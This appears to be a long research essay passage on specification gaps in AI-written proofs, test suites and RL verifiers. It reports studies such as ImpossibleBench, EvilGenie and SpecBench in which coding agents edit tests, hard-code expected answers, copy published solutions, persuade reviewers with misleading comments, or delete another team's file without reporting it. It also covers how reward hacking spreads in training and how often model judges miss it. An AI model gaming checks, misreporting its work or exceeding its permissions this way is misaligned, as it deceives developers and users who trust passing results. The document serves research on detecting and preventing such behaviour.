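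Current systems do not attempt this. They propose a translation and try again if Lean rejects it, but Lean can accept a wrong translation. For example, the polynomial *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* equals zero for every *n* if *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so *n*ₑ does not exist. Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses this function gets *n*ₑ = 0 and *r*ₑ = 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

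The theorem rules out a translator that is right about every possible input and never answers "I don't know". It has little bearing on a person checking one statement. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, but programmers regularly prove that a particular program does. Someone checking the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem compares two lines of text and can withhold approval if in doubt.

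The example also conflates finding out whether *n*ₑ exists, which is hard, with writing "*n*ₑ exists, and the equation holds" in Lean, which is easy even without knowing whether it does. The Lean version makes the hidden assumption explicit and leaves it to whoever attempts the proof. The theorem does undermine the hope of a fully automatic translator with a guarantee. Even with such a translator, people would still have to choose between readings, because, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out, an ambiguous sentence can have more than one faithful translation.

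Bastounis and colleagues also draw attention to the English proof that often accompanies Lean code. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The argument wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true, but a user could wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the original argument.

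They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. For instance, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They do not dispute the theorem, but they argue that mathematicians still have to referee the paper.

### How persuasion returns

A proof checker cannot judge whether the formal statement is the right one, so a person has to. If a person wrote the statement before any AI was involved, the AI has no influence on that judgment. If the AI wrote it, the person judging it also sees whatever the AI put around it, such as the theorem's name and an explanation in English, which could influence the judgment.

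Lean ignores all of that, but it can influence a reader. Suppose an AI had submitted the false Goldbach theorem under the name `goldbach`, with the comment "the difference is zero exactly when the two primes add up to *n*". This is true of ordinary subtraction, so a reader who forgets how Lean subtracts on `ℕ` may well approve the statement. The comment would then have persuaded the reader in the narrow sense, by changing their verdict through a false belief.

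Training could encourage this, because a system that chooses its own statements and earns a reward for each accepted proof does best by choosing weak ones that are trivial to prove. Developers would soon notice and add a reviewer to judge whether each statement matches what was meant. The reward would then favour statements that are easy to prove and look right to the reviewer. RLHF creates the same incentive to look right, but here it applies only to the statement rather than the whole proof.

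The errors described so far are weak evidence that models misstate problems on purpose, because people built the Goldbach example and made the mistakes in the Erdős problems. There is better evidence that a model reviewing statements would miss many errors. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) took correct statements of 800 problems and used a model to change the meaning of each while keeping more than 95% of the characters. Two judge models passed about 9% of the altered statements as faithful. If such errors were independent, a system that submitted 20 different wrong statements would have an 85% chance of getting at least one accepted.

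Those judges are old by now, but later results are not much more reassuring. The automatic reviewer in *Sage* (2026) agreed with the majority of three human experts on 71.1% of 45 deliberately difficult statements. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three wrong statements that an AI agent failed to catch in several rounds of reviewing its own work. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples. Gupta and Joshi mention a pipeline with 84.5% precision that translates answers into formal statements before proving them. Proof checkers rarely accept a bad proof, so most of the pipeline's errors presumably arise in the translation.

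In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had formal versions. A Lean user who went through those versions could not find one without a fatal error, according to Bastounis and colleagues.

People who cannot read Lean may ask a model to translate the formal statement back into English. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that the translation can make a wrong statement look consistent with its source. A model might, for example, turn "(*p* + *q*) ∸ *n* = 0" into "*p* and *q* add up to *n*". The reader would then approve a correct English sentence that does not match the Lean code.

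### Short statements and long definitions

The usual reply is that a statement is far shorter than its proof. A corrected version of Buzzard's Fermat example takes two lines, while Anthropic's proof takes millions. Several experts can each read the two lines slowly, without relying on the AI's explanation, but they can't do the same for the proof. The reply is convincing for theorems like this one. It works best when the statement uses only terms from Mathlib, because human experts have carefully checked its contents. Hales puts Mathlib at more than 100,000 definitions.

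It works less well for the classification of finite simple groups. The 5,600 crucial lines are only about 2% of the roughly 250,000 the file imports, but reading them properly is a research project in itself. Short statements can also be hard to judge. The Goldbach look-alike differs from the real conjecture in one operation, and experts found all those errors in ProofNet even though most of its statements are undergraduate exercises.

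### Fixing the statement before the AI starts

People can also write and check the statement first, then give it to the AI without allowing it to make changes. Comparator is designed for this. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems, that was started at Google DeepMind. After mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, formal proofs confirmed both against statements already in the collection. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also used the collection's statement, changing only details such as notation and imports.

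The same approach works for some software. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) presents CryptoProver, a system that starts from contracts describing what the code must do. The AI writes the internal specifications and the proofs, and automatic checks reject any attempt to weaken the specification. CryptoProver verified one production library in 11.4 hours for $467.

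However, a statement that nobody can change may still be wrong. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 unfaithful statements. A later audit of 100 problems found 14 more, of which three were weaker than the intended claim, four were unprovable, and seven changed the meaning without making the problem easier. Three weakened statements in a hundred is a low rate for measuring how good a prover is, but it matters more when a prover tries every problem in a large collection, because the easy proofs it finds will tend to come from the faulty statements. The maintainers therefore inspect every claimed solution to an open problem by hand.

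Fixing the statement first is also impossible when an AI discovers a theorem that nobody had thought to state, or needs definitions for a new theory. People who do fix statements in advance increasingly use AI to help. AI tools wrote most of the recent submissions to the collection, and reviewers use language models to compare them with their sources, though a human expert still has to approve each one. Using separate systems to draft the statement and attempt the proof would at least remove the drafting system's incentive to make the problem easy.

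### Sanity lemmas

A sanity lemma is a simple fact that should be provable if a definition is right. Trying to prove that restoring a compressed zero gives zero would have immediately exposed the error in the libcrux specification. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project that proves such lemmas about its specifications, including that decryption reverses encryption. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements, and its maintainers regularly run AI provers that try to prove or disprove everything in the collection. Most of the proofs and disproofs they find reveal a mistake in a statement.

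These checks catch false statements more reliably than weak ones. In the Goldbach example, a natural lemma would be that 3 and 17 work for 20. That is true in both the look-alike and the real conjecture, as it is for every other correct pair and every *n*, because (*p* + *q*) ∸ *n* is zero whenever *p* + *q* = *n*. Only a lemma about something that should fail, such as "3 and 3 do not work for 20", can expose the fault, and people are less likely to think of one unless they already suspect that the statement is too weak.

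An AI that writes both the statement and its lemmas can give the reader false confidence by supplying a long list of lemmas that all pass. The reader is safer choosing the lemmas without the AI's help and including some cases that should fail, though this covers only the mistakes the reader can imagine.

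## Test suites: what a finite sample of behaviour can show

People who test software accept a specification gap from the start. A formal statement about the sorting function would cover every possible list, but the suite of three tests covers only three. Programmers write tests to catch the mistakes they think likely and expect some wrong programs to pass, so they are not aiming for soundness.

A proof covers every input, provided that it states the right property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Until recently such proofs took experts years, so most projects rely on tests.

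### A program that is wrong once in a hundred

Suppose a program gives the wrong result on 1% of inputs, and a tester runs it on 100 random inputs. It passes each test with probability 0.99, so it passes all of them with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

A program that fails on a share *p* of inputs passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it fails on 1% of inputs, it has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, and it takes about 300 tests to bring that chance below 5%. If it fails on one input in a million, it takes about three million.

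The calculation assumes that inputs also arrive at random when people use the program. An attacker looking for a security hole chooses the inputs, so one bad input in a million may be enough. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models from 2026 to repair six serious vulnerabilities. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a vulnerability, or added fragile checks that made the tests pass without removing the underlying fault.

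The calculation also assumes that nobody picked the program because it passed. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, each wrong on a different random 5% of inputs. Each has a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests, but the chance that at least one passes is 99.7%, and a developer would keep that one.

A model that has access to the tests can pass them all without luck by writing a program that stores the 100 expected results, as in the earlier sorting example. The program can be wrong on any other input. Adding 10,000 tests would not prevent this if the model had access to them too, because the program could also store their results.

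### Knowing the right result

For each test, somebody also has to know the expected result. Testers call whatever supplies that result an oracle, a term unrelated to the question-answering Oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke. The difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker gave the classic account in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), pointing out that people write some programs because they do not know the answer.

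Leth (2026), in *Testing code when you don't know the right answer*, describes an engine he built to read a food journal and list foods that might be causing the user's symptoms. Neither he nor the user knew the right list. Approval testing, a common method, stores the current output and fails any later version that differs, so here it would only have checked that later versions repeated the engine's first guess. Leth instead invented journals in which he had decided beforehand which food was to blame. He could then check the engine's answers for those journals, and the results apply to real journals to the extent that they are similar.

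*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as never corrupting memory, from rules specific to one program, such as letting each voter vote only once. A tool can look for crashes and corrupted memory without knowing what the program is for. But a voting program that lets someone vote twice may run without either problem, so such a tool could miss the mistake.

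Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) examines bugs in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. To find such a bug, a model has to infer rules that nobody wrote down. This makes the model useful as an oracle, but its verdict is a judgement about what people intended rather than a mechanical check.

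Programmers can sometimes build an oracle instead. They can write a second version of the program that is slow but simple, and compare the two versions' outputs. They can also use property-based testing, which *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?* (Keles, 2026) describes as stating a general fact about a program and checking it on randomly sampled inputs. For the sorting function, a natural property is that the output is in ascending order. The function that drops repeated numbers has this property for every list. A tester would expose it only by also requiring that the output contain each number as many times as the input does, so choosing properties is much like choosing a formal statement.

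Anthropic reports that an AI agent writing property-based tests found hundreds of potential bugs in popular Python projects, including NumPy and Pandas. The researchers reviewed each one carefully before contacting the maintainers, because a failed test may only mean that the agent tested for the wrong property.

### Wrong patches that pass

The SWE-bench benchmark gives a model a reported problem from a real software project and runs the project's tests on the model's patch. SWE-bench Verified is the subset that human annotators judged to have clear problem descriptions and fair tests, so its tests should be better than most.

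Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by S. Rajan in which an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, using each failure to improve the next attempt. It succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, and on 18.4% with a single attempt. On R2E-Gym, another set of coding environments, it succeeded on at least 25.0%.

These figures, including the 28.5%, give the share of tasks on which an intensive search for wrong patches found one that passes the tests, not the share of accepted patches that are wrong. An honest programmer might rarely write such a patch, so the figures are a better guide to what a model could find if it were judged only on passing the tests.

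Enlarging a test suite shows how many ordinary wrong answers the original tests accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 28.9% when researchers used 80 times as many tests. But added tests can also reject correct code. On a similar benchmark, MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the answers that extended tests rejected, and on inspection only about half of those accepted answers were wrong.

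Real tests often have this second fault. According to Zeng and colleagues, annotators preparing SWE-bench Verified flagged 61.1% of the SWE-bench tasks they sampled because the tests might reject valid solutions. A model can fail such a test with correct code, or pass it by doing something else.

### When the tests contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created this conflict on purpose. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, and used a model to change the tests so that they contradicted the written task. In one version, a single expected result is wrong. For example, a test might require 7 not to be prime. In the other, the tests require two different results for the same input. The researchers told agents to put the written task first and not to modify the tests. An agent that follows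 these instructions must fail the tests, so every pass counts as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests expected one wrong result and 54% of those whose tests expected contradictory results. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the shorter problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected result.

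The models also cheated in different ways. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheating attempts. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but also wrote code that recognised the tests, kept track of earlier calls or interfered with the comparison of results. Editing the tests is tampering, which may or may not reflect a general aim of getting a pass. The other methods leave the test files unchanged and exploit what the tests check.

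These tasks cannot be solved honestly, so the rates do not show how often the same models cheat on ordinary tasks. For comparison, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. Nine of the problems had faulty tests. In one, any pair of numbers that meets a condition is a correct answer, but the test accepts only one arbitrary pair.

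| Agent | Hard-coded test answers, sound problems (of 145) | Used an incomplete shortcut, sound problems (of 145) | Hard-coded test answers, faulty problems (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Hard-coding means writing the answers to particular tests into the program or reading them from the test file. Incomplete shortcuts are harder to classify. In one, Claude Code solved small cases properly but printed 0 for all large ones because it reasoned that most large tests probably had that answer. A programmer might accept this as a best effort if the agent described it as one, but a test suite passes it just as it would a full solution.

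All three agents hard-coded answers far more often when the tests were faulty, though nine problems are too few to measure the rates precisely. Some of the cheating on SWE-bench-like tasks may therefore come from bad tests as well as from the models' dispositions.

### Features that pass alone and fail together

Code with no apparent tricks in it can also pass its tests and then fail in use. Large programs have many features that must work together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. A program with 20 features needs 20 tests to try each one alone, 190 to try every pair and 1,140 to try every set of three.

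Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the effect on 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a parser of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests that check each feature separately. Held-out tests then combine the features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables and that it can sort rows into groups, while a held-out query might ask for both at once. The written task already requires these combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both suites. The measure is

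Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 points lower than its visible scores, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. The largest gaps grew with program size, with the 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines, where one program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

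Code size only roughly predicts the gap (*R*² = 0.21). Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close it, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average, though none reached zero.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. Part of it clearly is, since one agent's "compiler" was 2,900 lines of code that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. But an agent that honestly tries to make the features work together and fails will also produce a gap. In one trial by Zeng and colleagues, an agent writing a web-page layout engine passed every public test but got the size of one kind of element wrong. Two of the public tests covered such elements, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. The agent may simply have misunderstood the specification.

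An agent's own tests do not help much in that situation, because they rest on the same misreading. In the same benchmark, agents reported 52% of the steps they failed as complete, with no failing check or missing requirement. The agents that succeeded tended to compare their work with something independent, such as the original program or an official set of tests.

Whether the model honestly misread the task or stored a table of answers, the person who receives the code has incorrect code that passed the tests. The two errors suggest different things about the model, but Δ alone cannot distinguish them.

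### Answers that the model looked up

In other cases the output is correct, but the model looked it up instead of working it out. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, each solved by finding a secret string. A program can check the string exactly, so it doesn't accept wrong answers. But some models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from files in the test environment. Without instructions against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time.

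Whether it matters that an agent copied a published solution depends on the task. A company that just wants a working patch may be happy with a copied one, if the licence allows it. But if the aim is to measure or train the model's skill, the passing result is misleading. Hidden tests don't help, because a correct copy passes them too.

The remedy is to control what the model can access. Zeng and colleagues block public internet access in 56 of their 69 tasks, and their verifiers scan the agent's files for copies of existing software and look for programs that pass their work to another program. These precautions are messier than comparing outputs, because the verifier has to check how the agent got the result.

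### Cheating rates in December 2026

Most of the models in ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie are more than a year old. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a cheating benchmark that covers 20 models, some of them current. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

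Gray Swan counts more than exploiting tests as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan's rates therefore cannot be compared directly with those from ImpossibleBench, and the figures of 54% for GPT-5 and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra should not be read as a fall in cheating.

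These rates show that making models more capable does not inevitably make them cheat often. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest models available. SpecBench also found smaller gaps in stronger models, whereas ImpossibleBench found that more capable models generally cheated more. These findings are compatible because a stronger model has less need to cheat when it can pass honestly, but is better at finding another way to pass when honest work can't succeed.

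If the lowest rate held on similar work, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in about 80 of 10,000 runs.

### Hidden tests

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero, since an agent cannot write code to fit a wrong expected result it has never seen. But the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing code to fit the tests they could read.

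Developers can also show the agent some tests and hold back others. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and were disappointed with the results. On the 145 sound problems, six of Claude Code's solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two of those six were honest attempts that missed a difficult case or ran too slowly. Three of its incomplete shortcuts passed all the tests, including the hidden ones.

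The earlier formula explains part of this. A program that only stores the visible answers will almost certainly fail ten new tests, but one that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes ten random tests about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The hidden tests in EvilGenie also came from the same pool as the visible ones, so they missed the same kinds of errors. SpecBench's held-out tests revealed much more because, unlike the visible ones, they checked whether the features worked together.

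Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the code was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating, and that hidden tests added very little. This complicates the case for choosing tests because they cannot be persuaded, since the best detector of exploits in that experiment was a judge that might be open to persuasion. The agents, however, had no particular reason to try to persuade it. People also reviewed mainly the solutions that at least one detector had flagged, so cheating that every method missed would mostly have gone undetected.

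Model judges are worse at catching cheating in larger programs. Zhong and colleagues found that they caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Hidden tests remain useful for larger programs, particularly if they are designed to differ from the visible ones.

Hidden tests stay useful only while they have no influence on what the system produces. If a developer keeps whichever of 1,000 programs scores best on the hidden tests, those tests have helped select the program, and the developer needs new ones to find out how good it is.

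### Altered and generated tests

Some good tests are already public, so it is too late to hide them. Many programming languages and file formats have an official conformance suite, a set of tests that any implementation should pass, and an agent could write the expected results into its code. Zeng and colleagues therefore also grade with altered versions of such tests. For a program that runs transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, they change details such as account balances. This changes the correct results, so a program that returns stored answers fails while a real implementation still passes.

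Changing the numbers in the official tests is a sound defence against memorised answers, but the altered tests need new expected results, so the method works best where a trusted program can calculate them. It also doesn't fill gaps in the original suite, such as a combination of features that no official test covers.

Generating inputs when the program is graded goes further, because there is no list of answers for the agent to find. Zeng and colleagues used this method to stop the encryption routine that reused stored results.

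How well the method works depends on how the inputs are generated. Suppose a tester checks the sorting function on random lists of three numbers between 1 and a million. Only about three lists in a million contain a repeat, so 100 tests would almost certainly miss the function that loses repeated numbers. If the numbers lie between 1 and 10, 28% of the lists contain a repeat, and 100 tests are practically certain to catch it.

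matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, describes a real case. Someone had argued that a generic program for generating inputs had failed to find a subtle bug in a widely used text-searching library. matklad wrote a more suitable generator, which found a different bug in the same version and then the one he was after. By his own account the argument is weak, since he already knew what he was looking for, but the second bug counts for something. He also warns that no such test is ever thorough enough, and recommends treating each bug that slips past as a fault in the generator.

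Language models find some bugs that test generators miss. At Google, Groß (*Fuzzers vs. AI*, 2026) compared a generator of test programs with a bug-finding system based on a language model, on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In six months, the generator found 37 vulnerabilities and the model-based system found 45, but only 25% of the bugs they reported overlapped. Further experiments put the overlap closer to 60%. Even at 60%, developers who used only one of the two would have missed a good number of bugs.

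Repairing existing test suites can take less work than generating new tests. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of MBPP that used 16 sample answers per task to predict which suites would accept wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted answers.

### Permission to report a faulty test

An agent facing an impossible test has little choice if it can only pass or fail. Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and flag the task for a person. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

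Instructions had a similar effect on the shorter problems. With contradictory tests and a loose prompt to implement the function and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. With a stricter prompt to stop and explain any test that conflicted with the task, and not to shape the code to pass it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. On SWE-bench tasks, the same kind of change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

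Forbidding cheating without offering an alternative has mixed results. In Kouremetis's study, increasingly severe warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test environment.

A model's report that a test is faulty could persuade a person to drop a sound test. In ImpossibleBench, a person can check the report against the written task, but harder cases would take expert time. Zhong and colleagues saw only a relatively small drop in performance on the solvable tasks when they gave models the option to report, so the models seldom gave up on work they could do. However, the experiment did not reward models for reporting, and a developer who rewarded reports would have to check that the reported faults were real.

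## What training does with a verifier's mistakes

A model trained against a test suite that accepts some wrong programs does not always learn to write more of them. In the training round described earlier, the sorting function that drops repeated numbers earned the same reward as the correct one, so both became more likely. Whether faulty programs displace correct ones depends on the kind of mistake the verifier makes and on how easily the model can repeat the output that caused it.

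### Random errors and the factor J

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on some other feature of the task or the answer, such as repeated numbers in a list. A model may learn to cause systematic errors, but it cannot learn to cause random ones, because nothing else about its answer affects them.

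Random errors weaken the training signal by a factor that is easy to calculate:

*J* = 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate).

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that a language model judging answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones, so *J* = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. Correct answers therefore received an average reward of 0.838, and wrong ones 0.336. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the difference between these rewards affects training, and that difference equals *J*. With a perfect verifier it would be 1, so if all this judge's errors were random, the training signal would be about half as strong as it should be, although GRPO's division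 by the standard deviation changes the factor somewhat. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, which gives *J* = 0.896.

When *J* is above zero, random errors should slow learning without changing its direction. At zero, correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and below zero, wrong answers receive more. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, making *J* 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flipped rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, even though *J* was higher, at 0.4, so *J* does not fully predict the effects of even random errors.

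*J* can be badly misleading for systematic errors, because the error rates change as the model changes. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and also any answer that contains the word "python", and that 5% of the model's wrong answers contain it. Then *J* is 0.95. If the model learns to use the word in every answer, all its wrong answers pass and *J* falls to 0, even though the verifier has not changed.

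### A rewarded keyword

Egashira and colleagues trained models with this rule on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so they could track true accuracy as well as reward. A small Qwen model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier, 82.2% with one that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, and 0.6% with the one that accepted any answer containing "python".

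Besides inserting the word, the model had started writing Python-like code followed by an invented result instead of working through the sum. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. By then nearly every answer earned the full reward, so training did little to raise accuracy further.

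To explain the difference, the researchers measured how each rewarded phrase was related to correctness before training. Their "conditional advantage" is the average score that GRPO would give to answers containing the phrase if the verifier were perfect. It is positive if those answers are better than average and negative if they are worse. They trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases, of which four illustrate the pattern:

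| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers with it before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tended to appear in good answers spread and kept accuracy mediocre. A phrase that tended to appear in bad answers faded if it was rare, because correct answers without it earned the reward more often, but came to dominate the output if it was common. The model rewarded for "Reason step by", a phrase from the instructions, ended up repeating the instructions over and over without answering.

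The initial error rate would not have predicted this. In another test, the verifier accepted answers close to the right number. When the accepted range was halved to cover only one side of that number, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate. A flaw may also have no effect if the model never triggers it. One model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the verifier were correct.

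Wrongly rejecting answers did much less damage. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other model, OLMo, padded its answers with repetitive English words, which kept the language detector from identifying the answers as English.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, are more hopeful about predicting the damage. They trained a model to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request, a task where a program can work out exactly which features of the request mattered. One of their flawed verifiers checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing extra features never made an answer fail. In one answer from late in training, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while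 the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised that score to an average of 0.871.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations (20.8% of the time for this one) and whether it tended to score too generously. These measurements and a short pilot run predicted the kind of failure that followed, though the size of the damage varied between repetitions. The method requires a way to calculate the true score on a set of sample answers, which many tasks lack.

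### Keeping what passes

The simplest kind of training on verdicts is to keep the answers that pass and have the model imitate them. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are correct, 1% are accepted errors and the verifier rejects the other 79%. Of the answers that pass,

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

are correct and about 5% are accepted errors. If the model learns to reproduce this mixture exactly, errors that pass become almost five times as common, but so do correct answers. The ratio is still 20 to 1. Filtering a second time changes nothing, because everything now passes.

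Errors gain on correct answers only if training strengthens them more. This can happen if the exploit is easier to repeat, as copying a stored answer is easier than solving a problem. It can also happen if the exploit carries over better to new tasks, as a trick that makes any test report a pass would. If an exploit started out 20 times rarer than correct answers and each round made it a third more common relative to them, it would overtake them in the eleventh round.

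Reinforcement learning can also favor whichever accepted answer is already more common. Moya and colleagues show this in an example with one prompt and three possible answers: one correct, one wrong but accepted by the verifier, and one rejected. The model gets more reward for the accepted answer it produces more often, so that answer's lead grows. With 20% correct answers and 1% accepted errors, the share of errors would shrink. On a harder task, where the model solves the problem 1% of the time and finds an exploit 5% of the time, the exploit would displace the correct answer. They warn that real networks need not behave this way, but the effect would help explain why Wu and Tang saw tampering return most readily when honest work earned little reward.

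The pass rate can also rise while accuracy falls. If *p* is the share of answers that pass and *q* is the share of passing answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is *p*(1 − *q*). In the example, this share starts at 0.21 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20. If training raised *p* to 0.60 and *q* to 0.70, it would fall to 0.18, even though the average reward had nearly tripled.

### Leaky tests and lists of labels

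Real test suites have flaws that nobody planted. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how these flaws affect training, and registered the main analysis before running the experiment. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, five times with each of two rewards. One reward came from the benchmark's own tests, about three per task, and the other came from about 105 extra tests per task.

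The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, but on new tasks the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was statistically unlikely. Wrong answers that the tests accepted did not become a larger share of the rewarded answers, even when Zhang doubled the length of training.

About half of the accepted errors were truly wrong programs, so harmless quirks of the tests do not explain this. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and the mistakes contained little for training to reinforce. On the task that produced the most of them, all 55 wrong programs were different. They looked like honest attempts, and repeating an error from one would not have helped the model pass the next task. The result resembles simple filtering, where the ratio of errors to correct answers stays the same. It covers only models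 of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs, so it does not show that leaky tests are safe to use with larger models.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found the opposite on a different kind of task. The model sees descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to find a rule that tells them apart, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks only whether the proposed rule labels the given trains correctly. A model can therefore pass by listing each train's label, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound".

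The researchers detected these lists by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again. A list fails this second check because it refers to trains that no longer exist, while a real rule still works. Models trained with RLVR, such as GPT-5 and Olmo 3, often gave lists, but GPT-4.5 and other models without such training never did. Across all models, 40 of the lists came from the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle and 84 at the highest.

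Those models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of one model and changed only the verifier. With the original verifier, a gap between the reward and the score after renaming opened midway through training and kept growing. With a verifier that renamed the trains before checking, the gap stayed near zero.

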